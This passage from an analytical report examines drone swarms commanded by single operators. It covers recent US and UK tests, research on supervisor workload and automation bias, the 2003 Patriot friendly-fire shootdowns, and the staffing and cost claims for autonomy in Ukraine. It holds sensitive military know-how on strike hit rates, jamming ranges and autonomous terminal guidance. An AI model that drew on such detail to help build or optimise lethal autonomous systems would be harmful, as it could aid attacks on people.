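Recent military tests have used far fewer vehicles than the OFFSET swarms. On January 13, 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator used three armed drones to destroy three targets at the same time. The software company Auterion (2026) called it the first live-fire strike in which one person commanded several small, cheap drones. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the attack, while Auterion's software handled navigation, formation flying, keeping the drones apart and the final approach.

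In simulators, one person can supervise three drones separately, so the test does not show that group command overcomes the fan-out limit. But the software approached all three targets at once, whereas an operator who had to guide each drone to its target would have hit them one after another, leaving the last target time to move or the defenders time to react.

All the details come from the company, which did not say how many attempts failed or how many people prepared the drones. Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* reports that the troops at the range conducted the test, but according to Auterion's own release they only observed it. The release is more likely to be right, since a company has little reason to play down the troops' role.

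Auterion's swarm software runs on every drone, so the group does not depend on one central computer. According to the Polish technology site CHIP, each drone will continue its assigned task even if it loses all contact with the operator. This makes the swarm harder to jam than one that relies on a central dispatcher, but an operator who has lost the link cannot call off an attack. In January, Auterion expected the software to be used in combat in Ukraine within months and possibly to enter US service by the end of the year.

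Britain has tested a slightly larger group without live weapons. On April 28, 2026, near Usk in Wales, eight small quadcopters searched a valley containing dummy armoured vehicles. Two scouts flew ahead, an operator confirmed the attack, and one drone then carried out a simulated strike while others kept searching, according to a Telegraph report summarised by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. The developers had already made more than 200 real test flights. Every drone still had its own pilot standing by, which Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) describes as a safety requirement for the day. The demonstration therefore used more people than ordinary remote piloting would have.

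The British Army has since taken over the equipment. Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, announced in September 2026 that soldiers had completed eight weeks of experiments with eight drones, and that more trials would follow in 2026 and 2027. Dstl has tested two rival designs, one from BlueBear, a Saab company, and one from a group led by Applied Intuition. In an earlier British demonstration, reported by Janes (2021), three operators managed a swarm of 20 BlueBear drones, about seven each, while also analysing what the drones' sensors found. Dstl has not published workload measurements or staffing figures for the new trials.

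British, American and Australian soldiers worked together on a similar task in a three-week trial on Salisbury Plain in June. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes operators launching up to six drones at a time. The software divided the search area among the drones and sent pictures back to the operator. The soldiers also had to confirm what the recognition software found, partly to improve its performance in woodland. The tags at Fort Campbell had made this kind of judgement unnecessary.

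Defensive swarms may suit group command better because all the vehicles share one task. Lockheed Martin demonstrated drones that form a barrier against an attacking swarm and shift position as the attackers change course, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. The company says the formation kept working when some of its drones temporarily lost their connection.

### Giving orders in plain language

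The US military also wants soldiers to command groups without learning a special interface. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offers up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch instructions into actions by many kinds of unmanned vehicle. Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, wants people to state the desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". Companies must pass a series of increasingly difficult stages to stay in the competition. Applications closed on January 25, 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published results.

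Plain-language commands could make it faster to give orders and train operators. The commanders at Fort Campbell had used their interface for years, and a newcomer would struggle with its nested menus. But the commanders already found it fairly easy to use the prepared mission plans, which started many robots with one signal. They had the most difficulty when they had to work out what had gone wrong, pick out individual robots or place one precisely, and a spoken sentence is a poor way to mark a spot to within 60 centimetres. Talking also competes with the radio conversations that they already found tiring.

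Donovan's other requirement, that the person in command always understand what the system is doing and why, is closer to the problems they described. A voice interface could help if the commander can ask which robots are disabled or why a group has stopped, and get a correct answer. The commander spent the longest period of overload on November 16 looking for that kind of information.

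## How supervisors lose track of automated weapons

At Fort Campbell, the swarm commanders struggled most when the network or the software failed and many robots needed them at once. Supervisors also make mistakes when they have too little to do. Researchers often describe this pattern with the Yerkes-Dodson curve, on which performance peaks at a moderate workload and falls on either side. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan apply the curve to military operators in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. These operators' work tends to alternate between long idle periods and short bursts of urgent decisions.

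### Too much work and too little

An overloaded operator has the information but cannot process it in time. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes how the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter would. The display did not show how fast an aircraft was gaining or losing height, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on paper. The decision to fire came four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. The system may also have attached the airliner's track number to a US Navy aircraft landing elsewhere, without alerting the crew.

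An underloaded operator has time to act but notices the problem late or not at all. Busy operators can miss problems too. In the experiment with four drones, problems that participants had not noticed caused most of the waiting, and a larger share of it in the busier session. The cause of a missed problem matters because more automation relieves an overloaded operator but leaves an underloaded one with even less to do.

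### Attention on long, quiet missions

*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), an MIT thesis, tested people who had little to do. Thirty-nine participants worked in groups of three in a mock control room, each supervising a separate set of four simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles searched for targets and tracked them largely by themselves. Participants identified the targets, approved weapon launches, and reviewed new plans that the software proposed every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Each had four targets to find, and one became detectable each hour. They could read, use the internet and their phones, or talk to each other. Software failures spoiled the data from nine people, leaving 30.

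The required tasks took an average of 1.87% of the time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. Participants were busy for 11.4% of the time, about 27 minutes, because they also revised plans and created search tasks that nobody had asked for. People who received a new plan every 10 minutes were no busier overall than those who received one every 30.

Hart used video recordings to classify what the participants were doing. On average, they gave the screen their full attention for 34% of the session (82 minutes), watched it while doing something else, such as eating, for 22% (53 minutes), and paid no attention to it for the other 44% (106 minutes). They spent less time giving it their full attention as the mission went on.

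Hart's participants had far less to do than people in an earlier ten-minute version, and they performed better in some respects and worse in others. Those who paid more attention tended to be better at finding and destroying targets, but the correlation was modest (0.37) and narrowly missed statistical significance. Busier participants were also better at this, but their extra activity interfered with the software's tracking. Extra work may therefore keep a supervisor alert but make the automation less effective.

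The experiment may understate the danger for armed vehicles. A hidden target in the simulation stayed available until somebody found it, so a lapse of attention did little more than delay the search. A supervisor who has to stop a wrong attack may have less than a minute. The participants also knew they were on camera, and the best performer could win a $250 gift card, incentives that a crew on its hundredth night shift does not have.

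### Lost awareness, lost skill and sudden takeover

A pilot who flies by hand learns what the aircraft is doing as part of flying it, but a supervisor has to make a separate effort to find out. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) divides the problems of supervisory control in air defence into loss of situation awareness and decay of skill.

Supervisors can lose awareness within a single shift. People who have been out of direct control detect abnormal events later and take longer to respond correctly, according to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*. Skills also fade over months or years. Airline pilots who rely heavily on automatic flight controls, for example, lose some of their ability to fly by hand. Officers of Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, according to an Army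 briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing said that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

Automation can also increase the training operators need, because they can recognise the software's errors only if they understand how it makes decisions. Pilots in Phoenix's Ukrainian bomber unit learn to use software aids in half an hour, but only after a month of basic training. Shortening the basic course because the software does more of the flying would leave pilots less prepared when the software fails.

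The two losses do the most harm when an operator suddenly has to take over. The operator must notice the problem, work out what the vehicle and its software have been doing, and act before it is too late. Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described a Patriot crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Crews are overloaded in that minute partly because of the long inactivity before it.

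### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested it in two experiments that simulated identifying people as enemy fighters or civilians from uncertain evidence. After participants made a judgment, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, but participants still reversed their identifications when it disagreed. In the first experiment, it made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen. In the second, participants trusted the most human-like robot slightly more than the least human-like one.

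Suppose an operator identifies 80 of 100 people correctly and the robot disputes half of the judgments at random, 40 correct ones and 10 wrong ones. If the operator gives way half the time, 20 correct answers become wrong and 5 wrong answers become correct, so the score falls from 80 to 65. Real recognition software is much better than random, and following it may improve the average result. But an operator who gives way this easily provides little protection when the software is wrong.

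*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions published in November 2025, suggests the opposite. Participants received advice from either a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned its moral understanding, and none reported following it blindly. When they agreed with it, they gave their own reasons. The two studies are compatible, because people may distrust a computer's ethical judgment and still believe it when it identifies a figure as holding a rifle. People influenced by a machine may also sincerely think they reached the conclusion themselves, so their written explanations are weak evidence that automation bias is absent.

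*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) suggests that military officers may be especially prone to relying too much on a machine's advice, because they are under pressure to decide quickly and the average officer may not know enough about AI to understand its risks. The paper also considers algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to reject a machine's advice, and says neither has been tested enough in military settings.

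*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports an experiment with four drones. Participants whose drones fired unless they vetoed the attack did best on several measures, but also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. That group had only three people, so chance could account for the difference.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

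In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly.

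Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their radar screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew fired and destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing its pilot and navigator.

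The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several failures behind the error. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault unknown to its crew. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world, and the Tornado matched that definition when it began to descend. Had the Patriot crew waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

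According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007) gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its operators. Cummings and colleagues put the time for vetoing a launch in automatic mode at about 15 seconds. These figures may cover different parts of the engagement. Even a minute is short, since participants in the four-drone experiment took an average of 82 seconds to solve a problem after turning to it.

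Two days later, a Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. By then commanders had begun keeping Patriot launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone had taken a second look.

On April 2, this precaution failed. Electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Hawley writes that the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

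Inattention does not explain either shootdown well, although Vane complained that Patriot operators lacked vigilance. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the symbol and responded as trained, without questioning it. The officer in the F/A-18 case was paying attention to the supposed missile but lost track of what the automation would do next.

### What the investigations concluded

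The US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules among the causes, along with training that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

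The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the friend-or-foe equipment performed very poorly, that air defence systems shared too little information, and that Patriot's largely automatic procedures did not suit the war. Such procedures would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but in this war Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. Because enemy missiles were so rare, those two aircraft still made up 18% of the 11 US Patriot engagements. A crew could see the system work correctly day after day and still face a high chance of error when it recommended firing.

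Army researchers traced the shootings to decisions made years earlier. Hawley explained in a 2007 review that Patriot operators had gradually gone from controlling the system to supervising it. Designers expected them to handle whatever the software could not, but paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could perform them. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not include this information. Crews practised "rote drills", and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that crews with so little training should not have been operating such a lethal system.

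Ding emphasizes procurement more. The contractor collected operators' feedback only when development was nearly complete, too late to change the basic design. Ding's account adds to Hawley's more than it contradicts it, and takes much of its evidence from him. Both accounts imply that telling crews to be more alert would have helped little.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Better alerts helped operators in the first study by Porat and colleagues. Marking abnormal readings and displaying all the drones at once cut the time needed to check one drone by more than half, to two minutes. Operators then detected most faults within about five seconds, and did as well with ten drones as with five. The changes did not help them find the cause of a fault or notice a drone straying from its route. The same five operators tested each version in turn, so practice may explain some of the improvement.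 Alerts also work only when the software recognises the problem. In the Tornado case, the crew received a clear symbol that was wrong.

Rotating operators is a reasonable response to Hart's finding that attention falls over time, but her experiment did not compare shorter shifts or handovers. Porat and colleagues note that people can lose orientation and situation awareness when they hand vehicles or tasks to one another, so rotating operators in the middle of an attack could cause the confusion it is meant to prevent.

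Adaptive automation gives the software more to do when the operator is busy and less when the operator is idle. Cummings and colleagues cite studies in which it improved performance and situation awareness and reduced workload. One option is to switch the automation off for a fixed period every hour to keep the operator practised and alert. Another is to adjust it using physical signs such as heart rate, but these vary widely between people and the readings are noisy, so Cummings and colleagues judged the method unready for operational use. The researchers at Fort Campbell estimated the commanders' workload but did not use the estimates to control the automation. If an armed system changes its own level of automation, its operator could also misjudge the mode, as happened with the F/A-18.

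There is good evidence that capping the number of vehicles per person protects against overload, since performance dropped in simulations with 16 missiles per operator. But a cap does not prevent boredom. Hart's participants had only four vehicles each and ignored them 44% of the time, and the Patriot crews were supervising a single system. A cap would have to depend on how often the vehicles need a decision, and operators on quiet missions may also need a minimum amount of work.

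There are strong arguments for training crews in manual takeover, but little evidence that it has worked. The Defense Science Board recommended exercises with confusing situations and surprises, and the Army added cases like the 2003 shootings to its courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that courses had not become much longer and that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He argues that simulators are of limited help because the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are the hardest to reproduce. He considers it unreasonable to expect people to reliably supervise a complex automated system, and warns that such a system is in effect fully automatic when its crew is poorly trained.

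In 2006 the Army also tried adding people, testing a battalion-level coordination centre that would take over firing decisions from the two operators in a battery's control van. The test gave little evidence of whether the centre itself would help, because its crews had not reached the required standard and conditions like those behind the 2003 shootings were still frequent. After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without permission, even in self-defence, and similar restrictions remained in 2017. A second decision-maker can catch a crew's mistake, but crews facing a ballistic missile often have too little time to ask for permission.

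## The claimed benefits, tested premise by premise

Armies accept the risk of inattentive supervisors largely because they expect autonomy to save people. The argument for that expectation has four premises.

1. Pilots limit how many drones a force can use.
2. Autonomy removes hours of piloting.
3. Other work does not absorb the people this frees.
4. Each drone achieves at least as much as before.

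So the same force can do more with fewer people.

Richard Drake argued much of this in the RUSI commentary on one operator running many platforms. He wrote that most cheap drones still have an operator each, which makes human attention the constraint, and that a force could grow by adding software instead of soldiers. Drake has led Anduril UK, the British arm of an American company that develops autonomous military systems, since 2023, according to his RUSI profile, *Dr Richard Drake*. The commentary lists him only as a guest contributor. FlightGlobal reports that the company's goal is to perfect "one-to-many" autonomy, which Drake urges NATO armies to buy in the commentary. He could still be right, but his claims need support from people with less of a commercial interest.

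The conclusion also combines two competing benefits. The army can use an hour of saved pilot time to fly another drone or to reduce the pilot hours it needs, but not both.

### Whether pilots are the scarce resource

The number of missions a unit can fly in a day is the smallest of three numbers: how many its pilots can fly, how many its supply of drones allows, and how many its ground crews can prepare.

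$$M = \min(M_{\text{pilots}},\ M_{\text{drones}},\ M_{\text{ground}})$$

Ten pilots who can each fly five missions a day could fly 50. If their unit receives only 30 one-way drones a day, it can fly 30 missions, and software that doubles each pilot's output would not raise that number.

Ukraine is short of people. Some front-line units are only about half staffed, according to an October 2026 Associated Press report summarised by the Ukrainian news site Comments.ua. The deputy commander of the Da Vinci Wolves assault battalion, call sign Afer, said his unit was at half strength while the area it covered had doubled. But the shortage is of soldiers of every kind, and the AP argued that drones cannot make up for it. Figures for drone operators alone are harder to find. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at RUSI, says Ukraine trained 5,000 in the previous year, a number he calls small.

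Some drone units have run short of other things, including aircraft and money. Pavlo Yelizarov, who commanded Lasar's Group, said the unit would have halted if the United States had not paid for 2,000 drones, according to Censor.NET's *If not for US paying for 2,000 drones, we would have halted*. In the autumn of 2022 the unit had only 10 to 15 aircraft. When it went public to support its expansion, it was looking for both people and money, according to LB.ua.

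Artem Bielienkov, chief of staff of Ukraine's Nemesis drone regiment, blamed organisation. In a 2025 interview with Censor.NET, *Chief of Staff of 412th Nemesis Regiment Artem Bielienkov*, he estimated that Ukraine was realising at best 25 to 30% of its drones' potential. He criticised poor coordination between units and called training "a complete mess". If he is right, better organisation could in principle triple the effect of the drones Ukraine already has. His percentage is an impression, though, and some of the problems he describes, such as poorly trained crews, are themselves a shortage of skilled people.

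Pilots are most likely to limit the number of drones in use when flights are long. If a ground crew needs 10 minutes to prepare a drone, it could prepare five more while a pilot flies a cargo drone for 50 minutes. A 10-minute FPV flight occupies its pilot only as long as the crew needs to prepare the next drone, so removing the pilot would gain little, because the crew could not work any faster. The premise that pilots limit the number of drones is therefore plausible for heavy bombers, cargo drones and reconnaissance, but doubtful for short FPV attacks.

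### How much piloting the software removes

Software also removes the most piloting on long flights. It cut pilot hours to about a quarter in the Lasar's Group example, whereas terminal guidance relieves an FPV pilot for about 18 seconds.

The Da Vinci Wolves were among the first to use group control routinely for deliveries, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). The operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly there without satellite positioning. The operator switches between them with one click and flies each by hand only in the last minutes. The operator and the system divide the work as they do in the bomber raids, so the same limit applies when several drones arrive at once.

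The most quoted crew saving comes from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company whose software coordinates drones from many manufacturers. It says three people can run a mission that used to take nine. The Wall Street Journal (2025) described such a mission, and Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces* summarises the details. One reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs attack a trench. The operator sets the search area and gives the order to attack once the drones have found a target. The reconnaissance drone then plans a route for the other two, which coordinate the order and timing of their drops.

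Cherevko (2025) reports in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* that the three people are a planner, a navigator and an operator. The earlier nine were presumably three crews with the same three jobs. Some of the saving may therefore come from treating three flights as one mission, since a single planner could probably have planned for three drones heading to the same trench without new software.

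None of the three arms a bomb, carries a drone into the open or guards the launch site. If each drone needs three more people for that work, the mission goes from 18 people to 12, a cut of a third instead of two-thirds.

The evidence behind the figure is thin, coming from the company and an unnamed Ukrainian officer who uses the software. Firstpost says the officer reported a two-thirds cut in operators. He is the better source, but he too counted only operators, not everyone involved. His unit had used the system more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight, and the company had tested 25. In Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*, Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, put the total at more than 70,000 operations. That number may include flights that use only part of the software, since one unit's 100 group missions would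 be a tiny share of it.

### Where the freed people go

Suppose a unit flies five drones, each with a team of six that includes one pilot, for a total of 30 people. If one pilot takes over all five drones, the unit needs 26 people. The number of pilots falls by 80% and the total number of people by 13%.

More drones per pilot would not help much. With $n$ drones and teams of $k$ people, sharing one pilot saves

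$$\frac{n-1}{nk}$$

of the staff. As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/k$, or about 17% for teams of six. A pilot who could supervise a thousand drones would still leave five people standing beside each one. To save more, the unit has to share or automate other jobs, and it can lose the whole saving if autonomy creates new ones.

| Five drones, originally with teams of six | Pilots | People | Change |
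|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | 5 | 30 | |
| One shared pilot | 1 | 26 | −13% |
| One shared pilot and one shared navigator | 1 | 22 | −27% |
| One shared pilot, navigator and planner | 1 | 18 | −40% |
| One shared pilot, but one extra technician per drone | 1 | 31 | +3% |

The fourth row is roughly what Swarmer claims to do. The last is hypothetical, but it resembles Yevhen Lesin's warning about launching drones automatically from ground robots. According to Euromaidan Press, he was cautioning against pursuing autonomy for its own sake. Such launches probably take more people because the robot needs its own driver, navigator and repair crew. Replacing one soldier who carries a drone into a field with a vehicle that takes two people to operate adds a person, though the change may still be worthwhile if it keeps that soldier out of the field.

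Real units have even more people per pilot than the example. Lasar's Group had 1,300 members and sent out 90 to 100 crews a night in 2025, according to Censor.NET's *Lasar’s Group*, or 13 to 14 members per crew. If each crew had one pilot and each pilot controlled five bombers, the unit would need 18 to 20 pilots a night instead of 90 to 100. That would free 72 to 80 people, about 6% of the unit, or about 12% if the unit keeps two pilots for every post so that they can rest.

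Tollast makes the same point about whole armies. People often describe Ukraine's separate drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, as less than 5% of the armed forces. He calls such figures misleading because drivers and specialists in communications, bomb assembly, electronic warfare and engineering support each operator. According to a headline from Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, 2.5% of Ukraine's military personnel make 35% of the hits on enemy targets. Taken literally, this means that members of the drone branch make, on average, about 21 times as many hits as other personnel. But the other 97.5% includes the infantry who hold the line in front of the drone crews and the people who supply them, so moving more soldiers into the branch would not multiply their hits by 21.

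Long-range drones need little steering but a lot of other work. Michigan Public's *Inside a secretive Ukrainian team launching deep drone strikes at Russia* (2026) describes soldiers unloading one from a truck and launching it as NPR reporters watched. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone used against oil refineries deep inside Russia, told CSIS that he receives a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages with minute-by-minute instructions, written by analysts he has never met. Software follows the route, which usually has more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences, but people have to find out where those defences are.

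A defender of the argument can reply that software will take over the support jobs too. The best example is Griselda, a Ukrainian program that transcribes intercepted Russian radio traffic and extracts names and places from it. Its founder, Oleksiy Teplukhin, estimates that it cuts the labour by 99%. That is a seller's figure, but a very large saving is believable because armies used to do this work in something like call centres. This is also the kind of work that software handles most easily, and fitting a battery or pulling a robot out of the mud is much harder to automate. Griselda's output also goes to drone operators, who fly out to check it, so saving analysts' time can create more work for pilots.

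No published study seems to have counted everyone in a drone unit before and after it adopted autonomy, so the claim that other work won't absorb the freed people rests on company statements and counts of operators. The arithmetic suggests a modest saving, perhaps 5 to 15% of a unit's people, where only pilots are shared, and several times that if one team can plan, navigate and fly for a whole group.

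### What each drone achieves

Sharing a pilot helps only if the drones still hit their targets. The usual evidence is the CSIS study's estimate that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, letting one or two drones do what took eight or nine. "Autonomous navigation" here mainly means terminal guidance, and an operator still confirms the target.

These numbers come from interviews, not from counts of launches and hits. CSIS reports that several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them. Their agreement is some evidence for the numbers, because front-line units have little reason to praise equipment that fails. But the companies sell the equipment, and people who talk to each other can settle on the same round figure.

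The estimate of drones per target restates the hit rate, so it is not separate evidence. If a share $h$ of drones hit, a unit needs $1/h$ drones per hit on average. Eight or nine drones per target therefore means a hit rate of 11 to 12.5%.

How much a unit gains depends on how skilled its pilots already were. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. Moving to 70–80% would multiply the average pilot's hits by about five to eight, and the skilled pilot's by only 1.4 to 2.7. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, which makes such a module, claims a two- to fourfold gain, which is in between.

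The rate may also leave out drones that never got close enough to lock on. If half the drones launched are lost before they lock on and 75% of the rest hit their target, the overall rate is 37.5%. A hit means landing within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius", so a tank is likely to be struck, but not necessarily where it is vulnerable.

A state trial in September 2026 provides a better check. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to fly a drone 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Two hits were enough to pass, and six companies did, according to RBC-Ukraine.

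A drone with hit rate $h$ passes such a test with probability

$$h^2(3-2h)$$

At 75% this comes to 84%, so about six of the seven companies should pass. At 50%, the chance that at least six pass is only 6%. The trial fits the CSIS estimate and makes a rate much below 50% unlikely under the same conditions, but the published conditions include no jamming, camouflage or enemy fire.

The defence ministry and Brave1, its technology programme, also reported that AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since January (Defense Daily, *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*). They gave no underlying numbers, and the rise could simply mean that units launched ten times as many such drones.

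Price matters as well as accuracy. Andrii Chulyk of Sine Engineering estimates that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, against about $700 for a piloted night FPV drone, according to Euromaidan Press. The $700 drone already has software that locks onto the target, so this compares terminal guidance with full swarm autonomy. The Fourth Law's module costs around $50 to $100, so a drone without one should cost about $600. The table uses the middle of each CSIS range and the same hit rate for both autonomous types.

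| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost of drones per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted by hand, typical pilot | $600 | 15% (assumed) | 6.7 | $4,000 |
| Piloted by hand, skilled pilot | $600 | 40% | 2.5 | $1,500 |
| Piloted, with terminal guidance | $700 | 75% | 1.3 | $930 |
| Autonomous swarm drone | $2,000–3,000 | 75% | 1.3 | $2,700–4,000 |

On these assumptions, terminal guidance is good value, but full autonomy is expensive. If each flight takes ten minutes, switching from the $700 drone to the swarm drone saves about 13 minutes of flying per hit and costs an extra $1,700 to $3,100. Few armies would pay that much just to save their pilots' time.

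Full autonomy makes more sense where a piloted drone would not get through. Sine Engineering argues that one automated FPV drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions. At that ratio, a $3,000 automated drone is cheaper than ten $700 drones. Sine Engineering sells autonomy modules and The Fourth Law sells the cheap add-on, so each recommends the approach it profits from, though both may be right about different missions.

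Raising the hit rate also saves far more manpower than sharing pilots does. In the example of 30 people and five drones, a hit rate of 15% gives 0.75 hits each time all five fly, or 40 people per hit. Sharing one pilot among the five drones cuts that to 35. Keeping all five pilots and raising the hit rate to 75% cuts it to 8, and combining the higher hit rate with a shared pilot cuts it to 7. If the CSIS estimate is even half right, most of the saving comes from software that helps a pilot who is still watching a single drone, so an army could get it without asking anyone to supervise five.

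The premise that each drone must achieve at least as much as before is slightly too strict. A unit that shrinks from 30 people to 26 can lose up to 13% of its hits per drone and still get as many hits per person, but it would then need more drones to get the same number of hits.

### More drones or fewer people

So far, units report their gains as more output, and a battalion at half strength would be unlikely to use them to cut staff. Ukraine's defence ministry, which is trying to spread the technology, says the Da Vinci Wolves doubled their cargo deliveries within a month of adopting group control. The ministry did not say how many deliveries there were, whether the battalion also received more drones, or whether it needed fewer people.

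A doubling is also much more than the staffing example predicts. If 300 people operate 50 drones in teams of six, sharing one pilot among every five drones would let them operate 57, or 14% more. The difference probably arises because cargo crews can load the next drone while the last one is still flying. They would then need fewer than six people per drone in the air, and the number of pilots would limit them much more than the number of loaders.

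The number of drones is likely to keep growing. In *Game of drones* (2025), the Polish state think tank OSW expects growth because Russia still has more conventional firepower. Kupriienko wants to expand a single swarm to hundreds of drones. Drake presents one-to-many control as a way to make large numbers of cheap drones usable, which is an argument for buying more of them. Lasar's Group was looking for recruits the same year it began giving one pilot five bombers.

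The Ukrainian officials and manufacturers who spoke to CSIS described their goal as taking soldiers out of direct combat, which is different from having fewer soldiers. The drone force could shrink in principle, but an army at war has strong reasons to use every saved hour for more flights, especially when the enemy is doing the same. For Ukraine, a fair version of the conclusion is that autonomy lets drone missions grow faster than the number of people who carry them out. A country at peace, trying to maintain a fixed number of drones with a shrinking army, might use autonomy to reduce the number of operators instead.

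### Safety, jamming, training and speed

Drake also argues that one-to-many control protects operators, because a small team can work from a sheltered position and gives off fewer radio signals for the enemy to find. This is reasonable for the pilot, but the people who arm and launch the drones are often in the open, and sharing a pilot leaves them there. Better accuracy probably protects them more, since one or two launches from a site give the enemy fewer chances to find it than eight or nine. No published casualty figures compare units with and without shared pilots.

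The claim that autonomous drones resist jamming has firmer support, because the mechanism is simple. According to CSIS, Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres. A drone that locks on to its target from 500 metres or more can cross that zone without its pilot, in about 11 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. One widely used guidance system also has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves a jammed area.

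Drones in a swarm benefit from being close to one another. In the earlier jamming example, where the noise was 400 times as strong as the pilot's command, a signal from another drone 100 metres away would arrive 25 times as strong as the noise. Small drones transmit with less power, so the real advantage is smaller. Links between drones can also fail without jamming. At one point, Swarmer's drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. An operator who has to approve the attack still needs a connection at that moment.

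Autonomous functions take a day at most to learn, according to CSIS, and Kupriienko expects ordinary soldiers who can outline a mission to replace trained pilots. But steering is only part of the training. Matlack and Gill counted 86 days for basic military training and the drone centre combined. The drone centre accounts for 35 of those days, so abolishing that course would shorten the total by no more than 41%. Drake wants operators trained as supervisors who define objectives, manage risk and intervene at critical moments, which sounds harder to teach than piloting.

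Claims about speed have the least evidence. Kupriienko says computers can work together far more efficiently than people, and Defense One writes that Swarmer's system would detect targets and plan operations faster than a human, but neither gives a time. Tollast makes a narrower claim, that planning software saves time when one team directs dozens of long-range drones, and he adds that without it, Russian salvos of hundreds seem to have been less efficient than smaller ones. Planning a salvo faster does the operator no harm, because planning happens hours before anyone fires, but shortening the time between detecting a target and attacking it cuts into the seconds in which the operator would notice a mistake.

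## What counts as human control of a weapon

The faster an attack happens, the less time an operator has to notice a mistake, and at some point the operator no longer controls the weapon in any useful sense. Governments disagree about where that point is. Much of the debate uses categories from Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, last updated in 2023.

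### The three US categories

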